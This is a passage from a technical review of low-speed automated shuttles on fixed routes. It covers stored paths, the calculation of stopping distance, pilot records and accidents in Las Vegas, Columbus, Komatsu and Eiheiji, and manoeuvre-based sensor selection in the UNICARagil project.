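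Perception becomes easier too. The road map marks where to stop, so the software does not have to read the stop sign. Engineers have already put the path inside the lane, so the software does not have to find the lane's edges. Konstantas and colleagues point out that some vehicles that follow such a virtual line need no lane data at all. The software still has to locate the shuttle on the path and check whether anything is in the strip the vehicle is about to sweep and whether the area at the next yield point is clear.

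The shuttle can stop for an object without recognising it. This is an advantage because a classifier may not recognise a fallen ladder or a person in a carnival costume, but a lidar still detects something solid. However, software that brakes for anything solid also brakes for a branch or a lump of snow.

A stored path is a bigger problem when something blocks it and stays there. *UNC Charlotte Autonomous Shuttle Pilot Study* (Golchin, Grandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the width of an Autonom shuttle as 2.1 metres. Suppose the shuttle drives in the middle of a lane 3.2 metres wide and its software requires 30 cm of free space on each side. The strip that must be clear is then 2.7 metres wide, which leaves 25 cm between the strip and each edge of the lane. A delivery van parked half a metre inside the lane overlaps the strip by 25 cm. A human driver would move over a little, crossing the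 centre line if nobody was coming. The shuttle has no stored path around the van, so it stops and waits.

In Ann Arbor, the safety operator then steered the shuttle around the obstruction with a hand-held controller. Without an operator, the shuttle would wait until the van's driver came back. *CASSI Program Development* (Searcy and Good, 2025) reports the same limitation from four pilots in North Carolina with shuttles from Navya and its French competitor EasyMile. Engineers can store a second path around a place where vans often stop, but not around every place where one might. Newer shuttles can plan the detour themselves, which requires much of the perception and planning that the stored path was meant to avoid.

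### Planning speed and stopping distance

The planning speed on each stretch has to be low enough for the shuttle to stop within the distance at which its sensors reliably detect an obstacle. Let *v* be the speed in metres per second, *t* the time between detection and braking, and *a* the deceleration. During the time *t* the shuttle covers *v t*. It then brakes for *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). The stopping distance is therefore

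*d* = *v t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The table uses *t* = 0.5 s and *a* = 2 m/s². These are illustrative values, not Navya's settings.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h | 2.1 m | 4.3 m | about 6 m |
| 19 km/h (12 mph) | 2.7 m | 7.2 m | about 10 m |
| 60 km/h | 8.3 m | 69.4 m | about 78 m |
| 90 km/h | 12.5 m | 156.3 m | about 169 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so quadrupling the speed from 15 to 60 km/h makes it 16 times as long. A faster computer shortens only the reaction time *t*, so it helps little at high speed.

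An engineer who sets planning speeds starts from the other end. The detection distance *d* is given, and the formula yields the highest speed that fits it:

*v* = −*a t* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*a d*)

With the same values, a clear view of 30 metres allows 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. A wall that limits the view to 10 metres reduces this to 5.4 m/s, or 19 km/h, which happens to be Ann Arbor's limit. A 5-metre view allows 13 km/h. The engineer can store the speed for a wall, but if a parked van blocks the view, the shuttle has to slow down during the trip.

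The range on a lidar's data sheet is often longer than the useful detection distance. If the beams are 2 degrees apart vertically, the gap between them is 35 cm at 10 metres, and several beams will hit a pedestrian. At 78 metres the gap is 2.7 metres, and a pedestrian may stand between two beams. The formula also applies only to a stationary obstacle. The sensors need more range for an oncoming car, because the car is also closing the distance.

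Bends impose a separate speed limit. *Enhancing Campus Mobility* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a shuttle whose software limits the speed to √(*a*ₗ/κ), where *a*ₗ is the highest acceptable sideways acceleration and κ is the curvature of the path (one divided by the radius). For a turn with a radius of 10 metres and a sideways limit of 1 m/s², this gives 3.2 m/s, or about 11 km/h. The curvature of a stored path never changes, so engineers can store this limit too.

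Harder braking would permit higher speeds. In an emergency stop at 4.9 m/s², the most that ISO 22737 allows, a shuttle at 12 mph needs less than 6 metres instead of 10. But speeds have to be planned for ordinary stops, when braking should be gentle enough for passengers. To somebody standing in the shuttle, braking at 2 m/s² feels like the floor suddenly tilting forward by 11 or 12 degrees. At 4.9 m/s² the tilt is about 27 degrees, and a person without a handhold will probably fall. Seated passengers without belts can slide off their seats. Chen and colleagues' shuttle never braked harder than 1.83 m/s² in its last 1,000 km, which suggests that 2 m/s² is sensible for everyday use.

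A shuttle that stops for leaves makes this worse, because it may brake hard when there is no danger. Searcy and Good say such stops limited the practical speed in North Carolina to 12 mph, although the manufacturers advertised 15 to 25 mph. This was also the legal maximum there, because the vehicles did not meet American safety standards and the federal exemption allowed them to run only on an approved route at no more than 12 mph.

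### Eighteen months on campus

About 6,000 passengers rode the shuttles in Ann Arbor, and nobody was hurt. Kolodge and colleagues report no major incidents and no case in which the safety operator had to act because the shuttle had failed to. The record is good but small. If the true rate were one injury per 2,000 passenger rides, which would be very bad for a bus service, there would still be about a 5% chance of no injuries in 6,000 rides. The operators also did part of the driving at junctions and around obstructions.

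The operators sometimes took over even when the shuttle could manage alone. They began to brake early by hand when pedestrians were waiting at a crossing, because the software would have stopped the shuttle closer to the pedestrians and more abruptly. They did this for comfort, not safety. Kolodge and colleagues recommend that operators take over only when necessary and that engineers regularly review the reasons. Otherwise a team that wants to remove the operator has no evidence of how the shuttle behaves without one.

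Building work was a bigger obstacle than traffic. It closed the service from late August to early November 2018 and again from late May to late August 2019, about 23 weeks or nearly 30% of the project's duration. After each closure the shuttles returned on a changed route. A shuttle on a stored path can't follow a diversion sign the day it goes up, as a bus driver can, because someone must first resurvey the path or at least edit it.

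Passengers liked the shuttle but had little need for it. Of the 318 who answered a survey, 86% trusted it, but 86% had ridden it only once, and 47% rode it instead of walking. The most common request, made by 71%, was for greater speed. The low speed made people feel safe but also made the service easy to ignore. Mcity had expected 10,000 riders in one year.

### Stops and takeovers on other fixed routes

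In *Evaluation Tool Kit for Automated Shuttle Transit Readiness of the Area*, Hong and Klauer (2022) of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute sort the events by what triggers them. An emergency stop is valid if the shuttle brakes for another road user or a possible conflict, and invalid if it brakes because of a sensor error or excessive sensitivity, for instance when leaves blow past. The operator may also stop the shuttle manually or steer it around something. Frequent invalid stops mean the perception software needs work, while frequent manual detours show the limits of the stored path.

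The University of North Carolina at Charlotte had a Navya shuttle on its campus from June to December 2023. It made 825 trips with 565 passengers, on a route of 2.2 miles (3.5 km) with seven stops and four sets of traffic lights. Golchin and colleagues classified the events in which the operator took over or the automated system failed. Better stored data could prevent some of these, but not all:

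| Cause | What happened | What stored data could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lost signal | The mobile, satellite or correction signal failed | Supply landmarks, so that lidar can find the position alone |
| Vegetation | Plants grew into the shuttle's path | Little, until somebody trims them |
| Another vehicle | The shuttle treated a nearby vehicle as an obstacle | Provide a second path where this happens often |
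| Blocked stop | The shuttle could not get in or out | Provide another stopping place nearby |
| Weather | Heavy rain or fog impaired the sensors | Nothing |
| Priority zone | Something was in an area that had to be clear | Define the area more exactly |

A separate category covered traffic lights, where the operator drove the shuttle through the junction by hand when it was about to stop at a green light. Stored data could not have helped, because they do not include a light's current colour.

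Lost signals and battery problems caused most of the interruptions to the service in Charlotte, while weather and vegetation caused fewer. Battery problems do not reflect how well the shuttle drives, but they still disrupt the service for passengers. Golchin and colleagues left out days when the whole service was suspended, which probably removed some of the worst weather. They also included lost signals only at junctions, so their analysis cannot show how often the shuttle lost its signal elsewhere, for instance under trees.

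Another measure is the share of time a shuttle runs in automated mode. It was 87% for an EasyMile shuttle that drove a 1.5-mile (2.4 km) loop at the Wright Brothers National Memorial on the North Carolina coast from April to July 2021, according to USDOT's *Automated Shuttle Pilot Tested at a National Park in North Carolina* (2022). The shuttle carried more than 3,300 passengers on over 800 trips. The Volpe Center (2022), a federal transport research centre, attributed a significant number of takeovers and suspensions to fairly common weather.

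The percentage of time spent in automated mode can overstate how well a shuttle with a stored path drives itself. If the shuttle waits two minutes behind a van before the operator drives round it in 20 seconds, the log may record two minutes of automated driving and only 20 seconds of manual driving. The number of takeovers per kilometre avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues' shuttle, which ran on set routes at a university campus in Guangzhou in the summer of 2023, needed one takeover every 13.34 km, or about 75 in 1,000 km. On a loop as long as Ann Arbor's, that would be one takeover every eight laps. This shuttle could plan its own way round obstacles, so parked cars should have caused it fewer problems than they caused a Navya.

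Chen and colleagues found that the shuttle's localisation became unstable when trees grew and their leaves spread, because the live scan no longer matched the one stored in its map. A large lorry beside the shuttle could also hide the features the lidar needed. The team programmed the shuttle to slow down whenever the localisation error became large, and the error soon shrank at the lower speed.

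## Accidents on fixed routes in Las Vegas, Columbus and Eiheiji

The Ann Arbor shuttles injured nobody in eighteen months. Shuttles in Las Vegas, Columbus and the Japanese town of Eiheiji also drove slowly on known routes, but they had accidents. None of the published causes is a map error, so these accidents are a good test of whether a restricted ODD makes automated driving safe.

### A reversing truck in Las Vegas

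On 8 November 2017, a Navya Arma shuttle began carrying passengers on a 0.6-mile (1 km) loop in downtown Las Vegas. At 12:07 pm that day, a delivery truck reversed into it. Keolis, a French public transport company, ran the service, and the motoring organisation AAA sponsored it.

The shuttle could drive itself only on a fully mapped path, according to *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The route had only right turns, to reduce conflicts with oncoming traffic, and Nevada's licence did not allow the shuttle to operate in fog, snow or ice. Keolis had tested the shuttle for three weeks.

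The truck was backing into an alley when the shuttle turned into its street. The shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres, tracked it continuously and began to slow down at 30 metres. Its software was meant to stop it 3 metres from any obstacle. At 3.1 metres, with the shuttle moving at less than 1 km/h, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. The attendant and the seven passengers then waved at the truck driver, who kept reversing. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre hit the lower left front of the shuttle's body. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles stayed in service.

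The truck driver had seen the shuttle and knew it was automated. The driver assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away, looked left, where there was a pedestrian in the alley, and looked right again only as the truck hit the shuttle. The NTSB lists the probable cause as the driver reversing and expecting the shuttle to leave enough room to finish the manoeuvre. The police cited the driver for improper backing because the alley was for outgoing traffic only.

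The map held the kerbs, signs and buildings along the path, but nothing about deliveries. Yet the truck driver had delivered downtown for at least 15 years, drove this route two or three times a week and described backing into the alley as normal procedure. Kloeker and colleagues wanted to store this kind of location-specific behaviour for Aachen. If the testers had noticed it, an engineer could have added a waiting point further back. The traffic rules alone would have been misleading, because they barred trucks from entering the alley from that side.

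The shuttle tracked the truck the whole time, so perception worked. The weak point was the planner's fixed margin of 3 metres, which is ample for a parked car but can be too small for a reversing truck, whose front can swing sideways. A planner that only chooses a forward speed along a stored path also cannot reverse the shuttle after it stops. A bus driver would probably have stopped further away, sounded the horn or reversed.

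The attendant could also have sounded the horn, but its button was on the hand-held controller, which was in an enclosed space at one end of the cabin. The attendant considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and said that this mode was not intended for emergencies, which was also Keolis's policy. However, when Keolis applied to import the shuttle, it had told the federal regulator that trained drivers would be in a position to take control if needed. The NTSB found that the attendant was not in such a position and listed this as a contributing cause. Keolis has since required attendants to take out the controller at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout.

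### A sudden stop in Columbus

In February 2020, two EasyMile shuttles began serving Linden, a residential part of Columbus, Ohio. Inside Autonomous Vehicles gives the length of the route as 2.9 miles (4.7 km). On 20 February, one of the shuttles, carrying two passengers and a safety operator, had just left a stop and was travelling at 7.1 mph (11 km/h) when it braked abruptly. One passenger slid from her seat to the floor. She sought medical attention, and the local broadcaster WOSU described her injuries as minor.

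Smart Columbus, the city's transport technology programme, suspended the service. On 25 February, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, stopped passenger service on all 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states (Insurance Journal, 2020). The shuttles could still drive without passengers.

EasyMile reviewed the stop and traced it to the steering. Smart Columbus' *Developing a Safety Plan for Self-Driving Shuttles* (2024) compares the fault to a steering wheel slipping slightly in a car. The steering deviation broke a rule in the shuttle's "safety chain", a set of rules that must all hold while it drives, so the shuttle braked as programmed.

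The discrepancy was inside the vehicle, and the safety chain stopped the shuttle regardless of the planner's output, so neither a better map nor better detection of other road users would have prevented the accident. The operator had no time to intervene because an emergency stop from that speed takes about a second. The operator could only have helped beforehand, by making sure the passengers were sitting securely.

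Whether the shuttle needed to brake so hard depends on the size of the deviation, which Smart Columbus does not give. A rough calculation shows what is at stake. If the wheels are off by an angle δ, a vehicle with a wheelbase *L* drifts sideways over a distance *s* by about

*y* = *s*² tan δ / (2*L*)

With a wheelbase of 3 metres and a steering error of 1 degree, a shuttle braking gently from 7.1 mph at 2 m/s² would stop in 2.5 metres and drift by 2 cm. Over 10 metres, it would drift by 29 cm, enough to hit a kerb. If the fault was small and stable, gentle braking would have been safe. However, software cannot predict whether a steering fault it has just detected will stay small, which is an argument for stopping at once.

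EasyMile changed the rules of the safety chain, within its established safety limits, so that they would trigger fewer sudden stops. It also agreed with NHTSA on changes that every American shuttle needed before it could carry passengers again:

- seat belts
- an audio message and extra signs warning of sudden stops
- more safety training for operators, and monitoring of their performance
- an alternative hand-held control for the operator

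An independent panel in Columbus recommended further changes, including simulating more incidents in operator training and moving a shuttle only in manual mode after an incident.

Most of these measures protect passengers during a sudden stop but do not prevent it. In a statement of 15 May 2020, Smart Columbus (2020) said the adjustments would "reduce – but not entirely prevent" such stops. Seat belts are probably the most effective of the measures, since they work whatever the cause of the braking. That May, NHTSA set out its conditions for lifting the suspension. By then the pandemic had put the local company that supplied the operators out of business, so Smart Columbus also had to find a new supplier.

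### A steering fault in Komatsu

On 13 May 2026, an automated bus on the line between the airport and railway station in Komatsu, Japan, did not react to a steering fault and touched a kerb in the station's bus rotary. It was running at Level 2, with a driver responsible for the driving, and had no passengers. The driver was unhurt, but the bus and the kerb were scraped.

Komatsu City's official account, *自動運転バスの縁石との接触事故の調査結果及び運行再開について* (2026), attributes the contact with the curb to a gap between the steering angle that the software commanded and the actual angle of the wheels, which made the bus turn too wide. Investigators found no fault in the steering parts that manual driving also uses, so they concluded that the fault was in the equipment used only for automated driving. They could not reproduce the fault at the depot in May or at the rotary in June, so they reached this diagnosis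 largely by elimination.

The city had that equipment replaced. It also added a function that stops the bus when the two angles differ by more than a set amount. A second function stops the bus before a steering error can take it off its set line. Automated passenger service was due to resume on 4 August.

Komatsu thus added the kind of check that had caused the fall in Columbus. If such a check is too loose, the bus can hit a kerb before it reacts, but if it is too strict and the bus brakes hard, passengers can fall when there is little danger outside. Engineers have to choose both the threshold and how hard the bus brakes, and they can't work out either just from knowing the route.

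### A parked bicycle in Eiheiji

The automated vehicle in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture, has an unusually easy route. It is a Yamaha electric cart converted by AIST, a national research institute, and it runs along a former railway line that is now a path about 3 metres wide for pedestrians and cyclists. According to Eiheiji Town's *自動運転「ZEN drive」の取組について* (2023), the Level 4 section is about 2 km long and has no crossings.

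MLIT's *国内初！ 運転者を必要としない自動運転車（レベル４）の認可について* (2023), the transport ministry's notice of approval, describes a cart in Eiheiji that follows an electromagnetic induction line in the road at 12 km/h. The stored path is therefore partly physical, and the cart does not need to match landmarks to stay on it. The conditions for its earlier Level 3 service, in MLIT's *永平寺ラストマイル自動運転車（レベル３）の認可*, excluded darkness, dense fog, icy surfaces, and rain or snow heavy enough to hide pedestrians from the sensors.

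On 29 October 2023, five months after the Level 4 service began, the cart hit the pedal of a parked bicycle at about 4 km/h. It detected the contact and made an emergency stop. None of the four passengers was injured. The town suspended the service and published a report, which The Japan Times (2023) summarised. The cart detects obstacles with a camera and a separate sensor unit, and only the sensor unit recognised the bicycle.

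With the same reaction time and braking as in the Ann Arbor example, a vehicle at 4 km/h needs less than a metre to stop, so stopping distance was not the problem. One of the cart's two systems had the information needed to stop, but the cart kept moving.

The Japan Times does not report how the software combined the two results, but the choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose that each detector misses 2% of real obstacles and reports a false obstacle on 1% of clear stretches, and that their errors are independent:

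| Rule | Obstacles missed | False stops on clear stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Stop only if both detect something | 3.96% | 0.01% |
| Stop if either detects something | 0.04% | 1.99% |

The first rule gives a smoother ride but misses about a hundred times as many obstacles. The second causes the needless braking that passengers experienced in North Carolina. Such braking does little harm at 4 km/h, so there is a good case for stopping on this path whenever either detector finds something.

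The town planned to improve the vehicle's visual recognition. That helps with bicycles, but the vehicle may still fail to recognise other objects, such as a suitcase or a folded pushchair. MLIT's 2025 collection of accident cases, *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介*, lists insufficient training of image-recognition AI among the causes of accidents in Japanese trials but doesn't name the services. The ministry advises against relying on AI alone where a vehicle must reliably detect a wide range of things.

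No map could have shown that somebody would leave a bicycle there that day, although bicycles are among the most predictable objects on a cycle path. The cart could not steer around it because it had to follow the induction line, and no staff member was on board to stop it. One person supervised up to three carts remotely, and the approval did not require a driver either on board or at a distance. During the trial service in 2020, an attendant had sat in the back, according to MLIT's *福井県永平寺町における無人自動運転移動サービスの試験運行の概要* (2020). The carts of that time also had an emergency stop button and a bumper switch that stopped them only after they had hit something.

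### What a restricted ODD leaves in place

A restricted ODD should be safer because fewer kinds of situation can arise and developers can test a larger share of them. The restrictions removed dangers in these places. The Las Vegas route had no left turns across traffic, and the Eiheiji cart met no cars at junctions.

But a developer can restrict only its own vehicle, not other road users. The truck driver in Las Vegas had no duty to drive in a way that suited the shuttle, and also broke a traffic rule. Even on the path in Eiheiji, which the town had closed to ordinary cars, people could leave things in the way. Limiting a shuttle to a fixed route also doesn't prevent steering faults or ensure that passengers wear seat belts.

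MLIT's collection contains several more examples, which the ministry reconstructed from real events. In one, a route bus hit the back of an automated vehicle that had stopped in a junction for a pedestrian. The ministry classes this as unrelated to the automated driving function, but it suggests that the bus driver did not realise that automated vehicles behave differently from human drivers. The collision in Las Vegas involved a similar misunderstanding. An operator who counts only software failures would leave out both collisions.

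In another case, a passenger fell because the vehicle accelerated. The driver had steered by hand around a stopped vehicle on a slope but left the accelerator under automatic control. Once the road ahead was clear, the system accelerated and the gearbox changed down, both as designed, and the vehicle surged forward.

Sometimes the stored data are wrong. In a third case, engineers had set the route to a bus stop incorrectly and had not checked it on site before the preparatory runs began. The vehicle came too close to the kerb, and the operator pressed the ordinary stop button instead of the emergency one. Such an error is easy to find on a fixed route if someone does a test drive, because the drive can cover every approach.

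MLIT counted one accident or incident related to automated driving in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024. It attributes the rise to the growing number of trials. The counts include only events known to the authorities, and the ministry gives no distances driven, so the counts cannot show whether the risk per kilometre rose or fell.

### Low speed and small injuries

EasyMile responded to the fall in Columbus by saying that its shuttles drive slowly "precisely for this reason", according to a company release quoted in Automotive Fleet. This is consistent with the outcomes in the three cities, since nobody was injured in Las Vegas or Eiheiji and the injuries in Columbus were minor.

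Physics supports it too. An unbelted passenger on a smooth seat begins to slide when the shuttle brakes harder than friction can hold them. If μ is the coefficient of friction, *g* is gravity and the shuttle brakes from speed *v* at a deceleration *a* greater than μ*g*, the passenger slides forward relative to the seat by

*x* = (*v*²/2) × (1/(μ*g*) − 1/*a*)

unless something stops them first. They can hit an object in front of them no faster than the shuttle was going before it braked, which is the speed a person reaches in a fall from a height of *v*²/(2*g*). The table assumes a friction coefficient of 0.3 and braking at 4.9 m/s², the limit in ISO 22737. The braking in Columbus may have been harder or softer.

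| Speed | Sliding distance | Equivalent height of fall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km/h (Eiheiji, at the collision) | 8 cm | 6 cm |
| 11 km/h (Columbus) | 68 cm | 51 cm |
| 19 km/h (Ann Arbor's limit) | 1.9 m | 1.5 m |
| 25 km/h (highest speed allowed in Las Vegas) | 3.3 m | 2.5 m |

In a sudden stop from 4 km/h, a passenger stays on the seat. At 11 km/h, the passenger slides further than the depth of the seat and falls to the floor, as happened in Columbus. Low speed therefore limits the harm, but the drop to the floor is the same at any speed and can be enough to break an older person's hip.

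According to Smart Cities Dive (2020), EasyMile also argued that similar falls happen on underground trains and trams, which brake more abruptly. That may be true of a single stop, but a fair comparison would also need the number of falls per passenger journey, which EasyMile's statement did not give. A shuttle that often brakes for leaves or small steering errors could injure more people than a tram that brakes harder but rarely.

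The Las Vegas shuttle carried 32,827 people in 1,515 hours over its pilot year, and an earlier shuttle in central Columbus carried more than 15,000. These long periods of operation provide little evidence about safety because neither passenger total comes with a count of falls or hard stops.

A low speed limit also does not protect a shuttle's passengers from faster vehicles. The truck in Las Vegas averaged only 1 km/h, taking eleven seconds to close a gap of about 3 metres, but the speed limit would not have helped if the truck had hit the stationary shuttle at 40 km/h. The argument that low speed makes shuttles safe is therefore much stronger on Eiheiji's path, where there are no ordinary cars, than on a city street.

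## A planned route from Aldenhoven to Alsdorf that decides where the sensors look

In the services described so far, stored data determined where a shuttle drove and how fast. A known route also shows the next manoeuvre, so engineers can decide which sensors need to be on at any moment. In *Situation-Aware Environment Perception for Decentralized Automation Architectures*, Henning, Buchholz and Dietmayer (2022) estimated how much electricity this would save on a trip of about 7.5 km near Aachen, between the Aldenhoven Testing Center and Alsdorf railway station.

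Three researchers from Ulm University did the study for UNICARagil, a German project that developed driverless prototypes, including a shuttle, from interchangeable modules. Their starting point was that automated vehicles' sensors already produce more data than the on-board computers can process in time. Processing also uses energy, which reduces how long a battery-electric vehicle can run.

### From the next manoeuvre to the active sensors

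Each UNICARagil vehicle has four identical sensor modules, one at each corner. Each module contains a lidar, two radars, four cameras, an inertial sensor and a PC that builds its own model of the surroundings. A central computer merges the four models for the planner. Each module covers 270 degrees, everything except the quarter-circle occupied by the vehicle itself. The edges of these overlapping fields divide the surroundings into eight regions: front left, front, front right, right, rear right, rear, rear left and left. The three front regions cover everything ahead of the front bumper.

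The method starts from the situation, which is a pair of manoeuvres:

*s* = (directional manoeuvre, lateral manoeuvre)

The directional manoeuvre is forward, backward, left, right, "manoeuvring" or standby. The list includes left and right because these vehicles can drive sideways. "Manoeuvring" means driving slowly where attention is needed on all sides, for instance in a roundabout or an area shared with pedestrians. The lateral manoeuvre is a turn to either side, a lane change to either side, or none.

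Next, the software works out how much attention each region needs. It uses "attention layers", which are rules that assign a number to each region. If *l*ₖ is a layer and *r*ᵢ a region, the requirement for that region is

*p*ᵢ = Σ *l*ₖ(*r*ᵢ)

summed over the layers that the current situation activates. One layer marks the three regions in the direction of travel. Another marks regions on the side to which the shuttle is turning or changing lane, and a third marks all eight regions during "manoeuvring". Each mark counts as 1. A region with a total of 0 needs no attention.

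The software then looks for the cheapest sufficient set of modules. If module *m* has cost *c*ₘ and performance *q*ₘ, it has to

minimise Σ *c*ₘ, subject to Σ *q*ₘ ≥ *p*ᵢ in every marked region

where the second sum includes only the chosen modules that cover the region. Henning and colleagues gave every module a cost of 1 and infinite performance. One module per region is therefore always enough, and the task reduces to covering the marked regions with as few modules as possible. Four modules allow only 16 combinations, so the search is trivial.

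Finally, the chosen modules process data only from the quarter-circles that contain marked regions, while the others go into standby.

### Driving straight and turning left

Suppose the shuttle drives along a straight rural road and then turns left at a junction. The layers give these totals:

| Region | Straight on | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Front left | 1 | 2 |
| Front | 1 | 1 |
| Front right | 1 | 1 |
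| Right | 0 | 0 |
| Rear right | 0 | 0 |
| Rear | 0 | 0 |
| Rear left | 0 | 1 |
| Left | 0 | 1 |

The front-left module covers all five regions that the turn requires, so one of the four modules is enough for both the straight and the turn. It processes two of its three quarter-circles on the straight and all three in the turn. A right turn would need the front-right module instead. In a roundabout, two modules at opposite corners cover all eight regions.

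These rules have a weakness in the left turn. While the shuttle waits at the junction, a car coming from the right on the crossing road is ahead of the bumper, in the front-right region. Halfway through the turn, the shuttle has rotated by about 45 degrees, and the same car is approaching from the rear right, which no active module covers. The software can extrapolate the path of a car it has already detected, but it would miss one that first appeared there during the turn.

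### The simulated trip

The vehicles were not finished, so Henning and colleagues combined a simulated drive with measurements on a single sensor module in their laboratory. They simulated the drive using OpenStreetMap data and a simple model of the shuttle's motion, generating one manoeuvre per second. The simulated trip took 9 minutes 15 seconds, at an average of 49 km/h. This speed is much higher than that of the shuttles in Ann Arbor and above the 32 km/h limit of ISO 22737.

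| Directional manoeuvre | Share of trip | Lateral manoeuvre | Share of trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 89.7% | None | 94.1% |
| "Manoeuvring" | 7.3% | Turn right | 2.2% |
| Left (sideways parking) | 1.5% | Turn left | 2.0% |
| Right (sideways parking) | 1.5% | Change lane right | 1.1% |
| Backward or standby | 0% | Change lane left | 0.7% |

One front module was active at any time, and a rear module joined it only for the 7.3% of "manoeuvring".

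For the power measurements, the team recorded about as many minutes of sensor data around Ulm University and replayed the data on the laboratory module in each configuration. Putting the module in standby reduced its median power by about 44%, but restricting it to one or two quarter-circles raised its power by about 2.3%. The module's object detectors are neural networks with a fixed number of inputs, so they do the same amount of calculation however much data arrives, and the computer does extra work to fill the gaps.

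Combining the simulated drive with these measurements gave the following estimates. The baseline is all four modules running fully all the time.

| Period | Baseline | Modules chosen by manoeuvre | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip | 0.171 kWh | 0.116 kWh | 31.9% |
| Ten-hour day, with 5 minutes of boarding between trips | 11.06 kWh | 7.05 kWh | 36.2% |

An earlier study, *Situation-Aware Environment Perception Using a Multi-Layer Attention Map* (2021), had achieved more on a vehicle with one central computer. Henning, Müller and colleagues replayed a real drive of about 5 km and chose the software according to road type. Total processing time fell by 59.0%, the median load on the main processor by 25.4% and that on the graphics processor by 48.7%. Restricting the regions did help in this study, because the tracking software no longer had to follow every parked car in a car park with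 no exit onto the road. The researchers found the planner's results plausible but did not evaluate how well the vehicle drove.

### How much of the saving needs a route

The 31.9% saving is close to the most this hardware allows. With three of the four modules in standby for the whole trip, the saving would be ¾ × 44%, or 33%. Better route data could therefore add only about one percentage point, but modules that used no power in standby would raise the limit to 75%.

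Much of the saving is possible without a route. Two modules at opposite corners cover all eight regions, so keeping those two on permanently and the other two in standby would save ½ × 44%, or 22%, while still monitoring every side. Knowing the manoeuvre saves only about ten percentage points more, and it does so by leaving regions unmonitored.

The energy saving for the day depends even less on the route, because about 43% of it comes from stops where passengers board. All modules keep running at these stops in the baseline, and all are in standby in the comparison. Any operator could switch sensors to standby at a stop, but people are then standing close to the vehicle, so the modules have to be fully running again before it moves.

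Assuming infinite performance is also optimistic, because it means that one module is always reliable enough. Henning and colleagues left redundant coverage out of their study. The cart in Eiheiji hit a bicycle that only one of its two detection systems had recognised, which is a good reason to have overlapping sensors. If every marked region needed two modules, driving straight would use two, a left turn three and a roundabout all four, and the saving on this trip would fall to about 20%.

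On a straight road, the front-left module does not process the data it records from the quarter-circle to its left and rear. Processing everything it records would use slightly less power and allow the shuttle to detect an overtaking car before the car passes the front bumper.

### Danger from an unwatched side

A shuttle that monitors only the regions its plan requires depends on the plan being right. If the map lacks a junction or a driveway, the software may not check where traffic comes from. Even with a correct map, the shuttle may suddenly need a manoeuvre that isn't in the plan. In Las Vegas, a shuttle could have avoided the truck by backing away, but these rules would have left its rear unmonitored while it drove forward.

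The 2021 concept partly addresses this with a layer that marks any detected object within 15 metres, wherever it is. The layer keeps the sensors on an object they have already found, but it does not help them find one approaching through a region whose data the software is discarding.

Henning, Strohbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Threat Regions From a Dynamic Occupancy Grid Map*, proposed a stronger safeguard, which finds possible threats without using a map or identifying the objects involved. Their example is a tractor that pulls out of a field where the map shows no access to the road. The software divides the surroundings into small cells and uses lidar to estimate whether each one is occupied and how fast its contents are moving. It groups neighbouring moving cells, projects their motion in a straight line for three seconds and checks whether they would cross the shuttle's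 planned path. If they would, the full perception software examines that region.

In simulation, the vehicle detected the tractor 2.1 seconds before the collision, compared with 0.4 seconds when it watched only the mapped road. In a harder case, where another vehicle travelling alongside turned across its path, detection came 0.8 seconds before the collision instead of 0.5. Allowing for an error of 10 degrees in the estimated direction increased this to 1.1 seconds.

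Whether that is enough warning depends on the shuttle's speed. The shuttle needs a warning of *t* + *v*/(2*a*), which is the stopping distance from the Ann Arbor example divided by the speed. With the same reaction time of 0.5 seconds, but emergency braking at 4.9 m/s², this is just over 1 second at 19 km/h and 1.9 seconds at 49 km/h. A shuttle at either speed could stop for the tractor, but only the slower one could stop for the turning vehicle with 1.1 seconds' warning.

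The check increased power consumption by only 0.8%, but that figure excludes producing the grid. The grid needs lidar data, which a module in standby doesn't supply. The check therefore conflicts with switching whole modules to standby, the main source of savings in UNICARagil. Henning and colleagues left the integration of the check with the attention map for later work. Keeping two opposite modules active would resolve the conflict but reduce the saving to 22%.

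The group later tried to save energy by keeping the sensors on but processing fewer of their frames. Henning, Buchholz and Dietmayer (2023), in *The Impact of Frame-Dropping on Performance and Energy Consumption for Multi-Object Tracking*, skipped lidar frames and used the tracking software to extrapolate the positions of known objects in between. With one detector, processing every second frame cut the computer's power by 28%, from 270 to 194 watts, but lowered a standard tracking score by 6.6%, from 77.1 to 72.0. Processing one frame in ten lowered the score to 44.5. At ten frames per second, a new object could then go undetected for up to a second, in which a shuttle at 49 km/h travels about 14 metres.

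*Advancing Frame-Dropping in Multi-Object Tracking-by-Detection Systems* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, used a camera to catch such objects. Whenever the camera detected an object within about 25 metres that the tracker had not predicted, the computer processed the current lidar frame, even if it was due to be skipped. This raised the score at the lowest frame rate from 44.5 to 52.3, still far below the score when every frame was processed. The trigger also fails if the camera misses the object.

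### What map input does to accuracy

The savings in Ulm are in computing and electricity. They do not show that a map helps a shuttle detect more. Testing that requires comparing a detector's results with and without the map. Several teams did this in 2026, but with data from ordinary cars, not shuttles.

A map of fixed objects can help a detector find moving ones. If the map already contains the kerb, the hedge and the road surface, the few lidar points that match none of these probably belong to a car. *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (Fu, Zou and colleagues, most of them at the robotaxi company Waymo, 2026) gives a detector with lidar and cameras detailed three-dimensional reconstructions of each scene. *Leveraging Previous-Traversal Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (Käppeler, Çiçek and colleagues, 2026) tests a vehicle that has only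 cameras but can retrieve lidar points recorded on earlier drives. *Compressed Map Priors for 3D Perception* (Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2026) compares conventional map labels, such as lane dividers and crossings, with a memory of each place that the detector learns by itself.

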